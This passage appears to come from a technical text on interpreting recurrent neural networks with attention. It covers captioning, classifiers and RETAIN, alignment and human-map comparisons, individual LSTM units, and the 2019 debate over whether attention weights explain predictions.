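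These estimates vary a lot from one draw to the next, so Xu and colleagues replaced the random draw with the soft weights for about half of the images during training. The "hard" model therefore learned partly from soft attention.

The next table compares the models on three collections of captioned photographs. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words. The log-bilinear model is an earlier captioning system without attention.

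| Model | Flickr8k, BLEU-4 | Flickr30k, BLEU-4 | COCO, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-bilinear | 17.7 | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| Soft attention | 19.5 | 19.1 | 24.3 |
| Hard attention | 21.3 | 19.9 | 25.0 |

Hard attention scored slightly higher on this measure, but soft attention did better on COCO under METEOR, another measure of caption quality (23.90 against 23.04), so neither type was clearly better. The evidence that attention itself improved the captions is weaker than it is for translation, because the comparison is with other teams' systems and not with the same model without attention.

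### One weighted average for a whole text

A translation model computes a new set of weights for every output word, so a source sentence of 20 words and a translation of 25 produce 500 weights. A text classifier makes only one prediction, so it needs one context vector and one set of weights, with one weight per word. Its weights are much easier to present as an explanation, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate over attention as explanation has mostly concerned simple classifiers of this kind.

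A classifier has no decoder state to compare the words with. Something else has to serve as the query, the vector against which the model scores each position. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, use a vector q that training adjusts like any other weight:

eⱼ = qᵀ tanh(W hⱼ + b)

After training, q is the same for every text. Yang and colleagues compare it to the fixed question of which words are informative. The scores still differ between texts because the hidden states differ. For example, "good" has a different hidden state in "not good" than in "very good", so it can receive a different weight.

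Other classifiers take the query from a text. When the task involves two texts, Jain and Wallace use the hidden representation of one as the query for the other. In question answering, the question provides the query and the model attends to the words of the passage. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025), a classifier for single texts uses a summary of the text itself as the query. The paper calls the vectors that the model compares with the query "keys" and those that it averages "values". In these recurrent classifiers, the same hidden states serve as both.

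With the weights and hidden states from the worked example, the context vector is 0.575. If the output layer multiplies it by 2, the logit for "positive" is 1.15, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.76. The attention weights are never negative, so a large weight does not show whether a word made "positive" more or less likely.

Yang and colleagues apply attention twice. The first stage averages the words of each sentence into a sentence vector. A second recurrent network processes these vectors, and another attention layer, with its own query, averages the results into one document vector.

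They also trained the same network with plain averaging, which gives every position an equal weight. On Yelp reviews from 2013, where the task was to predict a rating from 1 to 5, accuracy was 67.0% with plain averaging and 68.2% with attention. Across all six datasets, attention added 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The gains were small, probably because the network makes a single decision about each text, while translation requires a different selection of words at each step. Such classifiers can therefore do almost as well without learned attention weights, which is one reason to be cautious about treating the weights as explanations.

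### After recurrence

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence and built the transformer, a translation model based on attention, which gave better translations and took much less time to train. Newer recurrent layers have since been combined with attention in hybrid models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that three recurrent layers for each attention layer gave the most consistent gains at larger sizes, and *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes a hybrid with hundreds of billions of parameters.

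## What can be seen by inspecting attention weights and single recurrent units?

A recurrent network with attention computes a weight for every input position, so these weights can be plotted without running a search or training a second model. The network's hidden state is just as easy to record. But a plot of either shows only the values, and establishing what effect they had takes further evidence.

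### Alignment plots

Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their translation model's attention weights as a grid, with the English source words along the horizontal axis and the generated French words down the vertical axis. The brightness of each square shows the weight of one English position for one French word, from black for 0 to white for 1. The table shows how to read such a grid, using invented weights for a phrase from one of the plots.

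| | European | Economic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| zone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| économique | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| européenne | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The weights in each row add up to 1, but those in a column may not. If both languages had the same word order, the large weights would run from the top left to the bottom right. Here they run the other way, because French puts the adjectives after the noun.

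Bahdanau and colleagues published four plots, three of them for randomly selected test sentences of 10 to 20 words. Most of the strong weights lay along the diagonal, with exceptions such as this phrase. The weights matched the translations strikingly well, given that the model had received no word alignments during training.

Another plot includes "the man", which the model translated as "l'homme". French has several words for "the", and the choice depends on the noun that follows. When producing "l'", the model gave weight to both "the" and "man", which Bahdanau and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that link each word to only one other. The weight on "man" plausibly helped the model choose "l'", but the plot does not establish this. The encoder also reads the sentence backwards, so the hidden state at "the" already depends on "man", and the decoder might have chosen "l'"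 correctly from that position alone.

### Attention against word alignments

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) checked attention weights against fast-align, a conventional program that matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation. Their match score is the share of output words for which the source word chosen by fast-align also received the highest attention weight. Their probability score is the average attention weight on the source word chosen by fast-align.

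Suppose this source word receives a weight of 0.6 for one output word, more than any other source word. For the next output word it receives 0.4, while a neighbouring source word receives 0.5. The match score is 50%, because the word has the highest weight only in the first case. The probability score is also 50%, the average of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Translation | Match score | Probability score |
|---|---|---|
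| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In five of the six cases, the two methods agreed on about three in four words. In the German to English example that Koehn and Knowles plotted, all the attention weights appeared to be off by one position, yet the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation for this, and had seen equally large divergences with other training data.

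One possible cause is that the hidden state at a position does not have to represent the word at that position. If the encoder stored information about each word one position later, the decoder could translate equally well with weights that were off by one. A person reading the plot would then match each translated word to a neighbour of the correct source word, even though the weights accurately showed which hidden states went into the average.

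Attention weights can differ from fast-align's word alignments without being wrong. Koehn and Knowles point out that a verb's subject and object can help determine its translation, so a model may reasonably give them weight. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, found that attention agrees closely with conventional alignments for nouns. They attribute the differences for other words to context words that influence the translation, and report that closer agreement with alignments does not always help a model predict the next word.

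### Caption maps

Xu and colleagues drew an attention map over a photograph for each word of its caption. In their examples, the bright area for a word such as "frisbee" or "dog" usually covered the matching object. The maps could also highlight things that object detectors tend to ignore, such as water or trees in the background.

Xu and colleagues suggest using attention maps to understand wrong captions. Their soft-attention model captioned one photograph "A woman holding a clock in her hand", while their hard-attention model called the object a donut. If the map for "clock" is bright over the woman's hand, the model probably used the right region and misidentified the object. If the map is bright over the wall behind her, the word may have come from something else in the room.

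These are useful guesses, but Xu and colleagues did not test them. Covering the object and generating the caption again would be a direct test. The map could also mislead because the LSTM predicts words partly from the words it has already produced. For instance, "hand" often follows "in her", whatever the photograph contains.

The examples were also too few to show how often the maps matched the right objects. In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) therefore scored attention maps against regions people had marked for words in the captions. Training a model to match such regions improved both the maps and the captions. This suggests that the original maps had often missed the relevant region, and that the human annotations contained information the model could use.

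### Attention against where people look

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) compared attention maps with the parts of a photograph that people need to answer a question about it. About 800 crowd workers saw blurred photographs, each with a question and its answer, and sharpened only the parts someone else would need to answer correctly. Other people answering from these partly sharpened images were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs, so the sharpened regions contained nearly all the information needed.

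Das and colleagues computed the rank correlation between model and human maps. They tested two question-answering models with attention and a general saliency model, which predicts where people look in a photograph when they have no task. Many human maps favoured the centre of the picture, so the researchers repeated the comparison without those maps.

| Compared with human maps | All maps | Without centred maps |
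|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention network | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| General saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | Not given |

The saliency model had done well because it also favoured the centre. Without that advantage, it matched people less well than the attention models did, but their agreement with people was still weak. The co-attention network produces separate maps for words, phrases and the whole question, and the table gives the one for the whole question. The map for phrases scored only 0.048 without the centred maps, so the result depends on which map someone treats as the explanation.

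Agreement with people is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful. When the question was about the surface of a tennis court, people sharpened the floor, but a network might answer from the racket because it has learned which surfaces are common in tennis photographs. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) found rank correlations of about −0.20 between the same human data and its maps of the regions that two newer models relied on, but it argues that a model does not need to match people.

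High agreement can be misleading too. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 49 people as they described 200 photographs. They also trained captioning models, including one that combined a convolutional network with an LSTM and additive attention. The agreement between that model's attention maps and people's gaze was about 89% of the average agreement between two people, far higher than for the models with transformer decoders.

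Yet its weights were almost equal everywhere. The photograph had 196 positions, and the weights were as spread out as equal attention on about 195 of them. People's gaze was as spread out as equal attention on 18 or 26 positions, depending on the task. A rank correlation does not measure this difference because it uses only the order of the weights. Equal attention would give every position about 0.0051, but a position with 0.0052 still ranks above one with 0.0050. If the colours of a heat-map are stretched from the lowest weight to the highest, the first position looks bright and the second dark, although the context vector is close to a plain average.

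Christian and colleagues averaged the weights over all the words in a caption, which flattens the map somewhat. But sharply focused maps for single words would be unlikely to average out so evenly. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may match people better because people also look around the scene before deciding what to describe.

### RETAIN

In an ordinary recurrent classifier, each hidden state mixes information from many inputs, so the attention weight on a hidden state is not the weight on the input at that position. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for medical records that avoids this problem. Its recurrent networks compute only the attention weights, and each vector the model averages depends on a single visit to the doctor.

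1. The model represents visit j by a vector vⱼ, the sum of the embeddings of all the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at that visit.
2. One recurrent network processes the visits from the latest to the earliest and, through a softmax, gives each visit an attention weight αⱼ.
3. A second recurrent network produces a list βⱼ of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each entry of vⱼ.
4. The context vector is c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ × vⱼ), with βⱼ and vⱼ multiplied entry by entry.
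5. The output layer multiplies c by its weights w and adds a bias, and a sigmoid turns the result into a probability.

Every step after the weights is a sum or a multiplication until the final sigmoid. The logit therefore divides exactly into one contribution per recorded item, plus the bias. If Eₖ is the embedding of item k, its contribution at visit j is

αⱼ w · (βⱼ × Eₖ)

For example, suppose each embedding is a single number, w is 2, β is 0.5 at both visits and the bias is −2.

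| Visit | α | Item | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.2 | Skin disorder | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Later | 0.8 | Heart valve disease | 2 | 1.6 |
| Later | 0.8 | Anticoagulant | −1 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 0.9, so the logit is −1.1 and the predicted probability of heart failure is 0.25. The attention weight of 0.8 shows only that the later visit counted for more. The contributions also show that one item from that visit raised the prediction and another lowered it.

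This design barely reduced accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested whether the model could predict a diagnosis of heart failure from the previous 18 months of records. It had a 0.8705 chance of giving a patient with heart failure a higher score than one without, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression.

The researchers then examined one patient, who had been treated for skin problems before developing heart symptoms. The skin problems contributed little to the prediction and the recent heart problems contributed a lot. The predicted risk was 24.7%. It fell to 9.0% when they reversed the order of the visits, and to 21.7% when they added two heart drugs to the record.

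RETAIN's contributions are calculated with the attention weights held fixed, but changing the record also changes the weights. In the invented example, removing the valve disease would lower the probability to 0.06 if the weights stayed fixed. If the removal also changed both attention weights to 0.5, the probability would be about 0.10. The real patient's record shows the same dependence, because adding the drugs also reduced the contributions of valve disease and an irregular heartbeat at the last visit. The contributions show exactly how the last steps of the calculation combined their inputs, but not what would happen if an item were absent.

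Choi and colleagues also suggest that the lower score with the drugs indicates that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. That goes too far, because the experiment measured how editing the record changed the model's output, and the model had learned from correlations in past records.

### Cells that track quotation marks and line length

Attention weights describe positions in the input, while plotting a single unit's value against the text can suggest what the network stores while processing it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They coloured each character by the value of one memory cell at that point.

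One cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on until they closed. Another had a high value at the start of each line, which fell with every character until the line ended. In the Linux code, some cells responded to comments or to the condition after "if", and one became more active as the indentation deepened.

The quotation cell held its value over a passage of about 230 characters, although the error signal during training reached back only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues think the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. If nothing new were added to the cell, a forget gate of 0.99 would leave only 10% of the original value after 230 steps, while a gate of 0.999 would leave 79%.

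The researchers found these cells by inspection and did not test whether changing the cells' values changed the predictions. The LSTM predicted text better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, especially for characters such as closing brackets, so the network as a whole used long-range information. This doesn't establish that it relied on the cells in the plots.

### The sentiment unit

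Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, went further and changed a unit. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model learned only to predict the next byte of text, roughly one character, without labels for positive or negative reviews.

They then trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from the units' final values, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. On film reviews from IMDB, the values of one unit formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

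So the unit contained almost all the information about sentiment that this classifier could extract. The other units may have duplicated that information, in which case a classifier without the sentiment unit might do nearly as well.

To test the unit's influence, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews. At 1, the model wrote praise for products such as a hammock and a pair of trousers. At −1, it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some of these reviews also contained praise, including one that began "Great little item" before criticising how it attached to a crib. The unit therefore had a strong causal effect on the text but did not control it completely. Radford and colleagues reported random samples rather than a success rate, and holding the value at an extreme throughout a review may have effects that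 ordinary values don't.

### Activation maximisation for text

Plots like these depend on which texts researchers choose. Activation maximisation could in principle find the text that a unit responds to most, but text is much harder to optimise than an image because a gradient step usually produces a vector that does not match any word.

Suppose the embeddings of "film", "good" and "awful" are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a unit's activation rises with the first number. A gradient step from "film" might lead to (0.4, 1), which is not any word's embedding. The nearest word is still "film", so rounding to it undoes the step. More steps might lead to (5, 1), where the activation is high. The nearest word is now "good", but the unit's activation on that word may be much lower.

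In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) ran into this problem with a model trained on image captions. One of its two GRUs predicted the next word and the other predicted visual features of the scene. When they optimised embeddings directly, the average cosine similarity between an optimised embedding and that of the nearest real word was only 0.24 out of 1.

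They also tried giving every word in the vocabulary a share of each position, with shares that added up to 1. The search could then settle on a blend, such as half "cat" and half "car", which the network had never received in training. Their solution, the Gumbel softmax, gradually forces each position towards a single word:

p′ = softmax[(log p + g) / τ]

Here p is the list of shares, g is a list of random numbers and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the random numbers, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same when τ is 1. They become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 when τ is 0.5, and the first word's share exceeds 0.99 when τ is 0.1. The random numbers change which word has the largest share. In this example, the three words would have it 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the search keeps trying alternatives.

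Poerner and colleagues compared the results with the five-word sequences in the captions that produced the strongest activations. Their method produced significantly higher activations in both GRUs and in the output layers. The examples below keep the spelling of the model's vocabulary.

| Output neuron | Best sequence in the captions | Activation | Best sequence from the search | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
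| Visual neuron 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Next word "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |

The caption for "race" suggests only horse racing, but the search also found motorcycles. The two kinds of race rarely appear in one caption, so searching real text could easily miss the combination. Words such as "a" and "and", which appear in the captions only because people write grammatically, had little effect on the visual neurons. For "umbrella", the search result kept "under an", which suggests that the next-word model used some grammar.

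Like many synthetic images, these sequences have the weakness of being unlike anything the network normally receives. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore searched for fluent prompts that also produced strong activations. But fluency may not be necessary. In *ADAPT* (2026), prompts from a method with no fluency constraint tended to be easier to interpret the more strongly they activated their target (a correlation of 0.645). The targets have also changed, with *ContextBench* (2025) favouring features from sparse autoencoders over single neurons.

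### Correlation, alignment and causal effect

The evidence from these methods supports different kinds of claim.

| Observation | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A cell is on inside quotation marks | A correlation with the text | Whether predictions depend on the cell |
| One unit separates positive from negative reviews | A correlation with sentiment | Whether the network needs the unit |
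| Attention weights match fast-align or human maps | Alignment with an outside standard | Whether those positions determined the output |
| Fixing the sentiment unit changes the generated reviews | A causal effect on the text | What the unit does at ordinary values |

Showing that a unit causes a behaviour, rather than just correlating with it, requires an intervention. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". They set each of the model's 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

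Removing either of two units had an exceptional effect. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about what guessing would give. Without unit 988, accuracy on the reverse case, such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. When the verb directly followed the subject, removing either unit reduced accuracy only slightly.

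The gates explained how the units worked. The add gate let in the subject's number and then largely closed, while the forget gate stayed near 1 until the verb. At first, Lakretz and colleagues could also decode the subject's number from the rest of the network. But after the second noun, those other units represented that noun's number instead, so they would have led to the wrong verb. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) notes that decoding information from a model does not establish that the model uses it.

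Similar interventions work on large language models, though they usually target groups of units or directions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% when random units were removed. The average effect ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across seven models.

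*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a single direction that represents sentiment and removed it. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. If guessing gave 50%, a score of 90% would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas, where the model had stored a summary of the sentiment so far, caused nearly half of this loss. If a recurrent network also stores summaries at commas, a large attention weight on a comma may reflect the words before it.

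## Do attention weights show which words drove a prediction?

In 2019, three teams changed the attention weights of text classifiers and drew different conclusions. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, called attention weights a noisy indicator of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted part of the evidence against attention but argued that the rest did not support such a general conclusion.

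### Two requirements for an explanation

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights are faithful. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that different weights should lead to a different prediction. If a model gives the same output when its attention moves to other words, they argued, a heat-map of those other words explains the prediction just as well.

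They tested seven binary classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They also tested four question-answering tasks and one inference task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with additive attention. For contrast, they trained a model without recurrence, called the averaging model below, in which each hidden state depends on one word's embedding and attention averages these states.

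### Agreement with gradients

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient importance using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. It is the share of word pairs in a text that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Four words form six pairs, so if the measures agree on five, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means agreement on 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

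The table shows average correlations with attention. Where there are two numbers, the average varied between the predicted classes.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
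| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

In the BiLSTM, attention correlated only modestly with the other measures, and hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups. The correlation was statistically significant for every discharge summary in the Diabetes data but for only about 59% of the SST sentences. This difference is mostly due to length, since even a weak correlation becomes significant over enough words, and a summary averages 1,858 words while an SST sentence averages 19.

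Part of the averaging model's higher score follows from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, to measure what happens when a word changes slightly but keeps its share of the attention. If w is the output layer's list of weights, the logit is

w · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …)

In the averaging model, word t affects only hₜ, so its gradient is αₜ times the word's effect on w · hₜ. The attention weight is therefore a factor in the gradient it is being compared with. In the BiLSTM, each word affects many hidden states, so its gradient depends on many attention weights.

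Leave-one-out scores avoid this complication because the whole model runs again without the word and computes new attention weights. Their agreement with attention was also higher in the averaging model than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average. The recurrent encoder therefore accounts for much of the disagreement between these scores and attention.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that Kendall's τ can underrate attention. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and if two measures rank those words arbitrarily, the correlation falls even when both agree on the few words that matter. But this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On average, that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out scores, with SNLI as the only exception. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention identifies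 the few most important words correctly and misranks only the rest.

### The same prediction from other weights

Jain and Wallace tested the second property by changing a trained model's attention weights while keeping its hidden states fixed. One of their examples is a review that called a film "a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" stood out in the attention heat-map.

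They first shuffled the weights among the words at random, recomputed the output, and repeated this 100 times. For the film review, the median change in the output was 0.006. In many texts across the datasets, one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights barely changed the output.

They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights, α and α̃, with their average, m:

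JSD(α, α̃) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(α̃‖m)

Identical weights have a divergence of 0. For a text of two words, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a divergence of 0.37. The maximum, about 0.69, occurs when the two sets give weight to entirely different words.

For the film review, the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum.

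Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that such alternatives are easy to find in a classifier with two classes, because its output depends on a single number. In the earlier worked example, weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on the hidden states 1, 0 and −1 gave an average of 0.575. The weights 0.575, 0.425 and 0 give the same average, and so do 0.7875, 0 and 0.2125. An IMDB review has 179 words on average, so the search can adjust 179 weights under only two conditions: the weights must add up to 1, and the weighted average of the hidden states must stay almost the same.

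The Diabetes data were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries strongly indicate the diagnosis, so the prediction changes sharply when the model no longer attends to them.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

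Serrano and Smith set an easier standard by asking only whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer, not the important words in the text. These inputs are hidden states that may already combine information from many words.

Their method sets one or more attention weights to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to 1. Without rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero, and the output layer would receive vectors unlike any it received in training. Suppose a review has three sentences with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the output layer converts the sentences' vectors into scores of 0.1, 2 and −1. If the weighted total is above zero, the model classifies the review as "good".

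| Sentence removed | New weights | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.45 | Good |
| First | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.80 | Good |
| Second | 0.71, 0, 0.29 | −0.21 | Bad |

The first sentence has the largest weight, but the second is the one that decides the outcome.

Serrano and Smith ran this test on 24 models, one for each combination of six designs and four datasets. Some used the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, in which the last attention layer weights whole sentences. The table gives results for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

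| Dataset | Number of classes | Average number of sentences | Decisions changed by removing the top sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topic) | 10 | 6.2 | 9% |
| IMDB (rating) | 10 | 16.2 | 14% |
| Amazon (rating) | 5 | 4.3 | 10% |
| Yelp (rating) | 5 | 7.0 | 10% |

Attention was much better than chance here at identifying sentences that affected the decision. On Yahoo Answers, removing the sentence with the most attention changed the decision in 8.7% of cases where removing a random sentence did not, while the reverse happened in 1.3% of cases. But in about nine cases out of ten, the decision stayed the same without the sentence with the most attention. Serrano and Smith found this startling for texts with so few sentences. They think several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision, as "terrible" and "awful" each did in the earlier example.

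They therefore also removed sets of items, working down a ranking until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and with that gradient multiplied by the weight. In the three-sentence example, the gradients are proportional to 0.1, 2 and −1. The gradient ranking puts the decisive second sentence first and needs one removal, while the attention ranking needs two.

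Ranking items by attention usually worked better than ordering them at random but worse than ranking them by gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking gave a smaller decisive set than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it gave a smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as a larger one. Even the better rankings often gave decisive sets that contained a surprisingly large share of the items. Some models had a single attention layer over hundreds of words, and a list of most of those words would not be a useful explanation.

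In the eight models without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradient, or better. This fits the results of Jain and Wallace's averaging model.

The advantage of gradients over attention came from identifying sets of important items. When Serrano and Smith removed only the top-ranked item, attention's choice changed more decisions than the gradient's in 14 of the 24 models. Attention was quite good at choosing one important item but poor at finding everything a decision depended on. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report that removing the features attention ranks highly changes the decision less often, which is too broad a summary.

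The test also suits gradients because they show whether an item supports or opposes the winning class, which attention weights can't do. Removing an item that opposes that class only strengthens the decision. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if importance meant influence towards any class.

### What Wiegreffe and Pinter tested

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with layers that learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced these weights separately for each text, without training a model to produce the alternatives.

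They proposed four tests and ran them on the two-class tasks with LSTMs. Their scores are F1 scores for the positive class. F1 combines precision, P, the share of the model's positive answers that are right, with recall, R, the share of actual positives that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect model scores 1.

In the first test, the same model was trained with equal attention weights on every word to see whether it needed learned attention.

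| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention helped almost not at all on the last two tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that altering the attention weights of such a model cannot show whether attention explains its predictions, so they dropped both tasks from their other tests. They kept SST as a borderline case. Dropping the two tasks excludes 20 Newsgroups, where attention agreed least with gradients. But the correlations on the remaining tasks were still weak, at around 0.4 even for Diabetes, where learned attention helped most.

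Jain and Wallace called their alternative attention weights very different from the originals, but they hadn't measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this by training eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, they varied a lot for patients without the disease, so the large differences Jain and Wallace found for those patients were less remarkable.

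*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also reports very unstable attention on the Diabetes data, and warns that this can lead to misinterpretation. Heat-maps that differ between seeds may both be correct, since the two models may rely on different words. But because of this variation, a heat-map from one model should not be presented as a fact about the task, such as which words in a hospital record indicate diabetes.

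In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the LSTM's attention weights are still useful when frozen and used in a simpler model. They trained a small network that processes each word without information about its neighbours, then takes a weighted average of the results. They compared four sources for the weights in that average.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
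|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the small network scored higher with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outscored the full LSTM whose attention weights were all equal, for example by 0.753 to 0.706 on Diabetes. This is good evidence that the LSTM's learned weights are not arbitrary and tend to favour informative words.

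This result is weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM computes its weights from the whole text, so the weights could encode part of its conclusion. If the LSTM always attended to "film" in positive reviews and to "the" in negative ones, the small network could classify reviews from those two words, though neither expresses an opinion. This does not always happen, however, since the adversarial LSTM also used the whole text and its weights were mostly poor guides.

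**Adversarial training.** To obtain that adversarial LSTM, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new model, a, to copy the predictions ŷ of an ordinary model, b, while using different attention weights:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b)

TVD measures the difference between the two models' probabilities in the same way as Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out scores. λ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the ordinary ones. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method requires one set of model parameters that works for every text. The next table gives the F1 score of the best model whose weights diverged from the ordinary ones by at least 0.4 on average, and then the score at the largest divergence reached.

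| Dataset | Ordinary model | Best adversarial model (divergence) | At the largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.645 (0.69) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.872 (0.69) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.811 (0.65) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.888 (0.69) |

These results support much of what Jain and Wallace claimed, since properly trained models can match an ordinary model's accuracy with substantially different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, but show that the original search overestimated how far the weights could move for a given change in the predictions. On the SST dataset, the weights could change greatly with little effect on the predictions, but on the Diabetes dataset the most extreme weights came with a large loss of accuracy.

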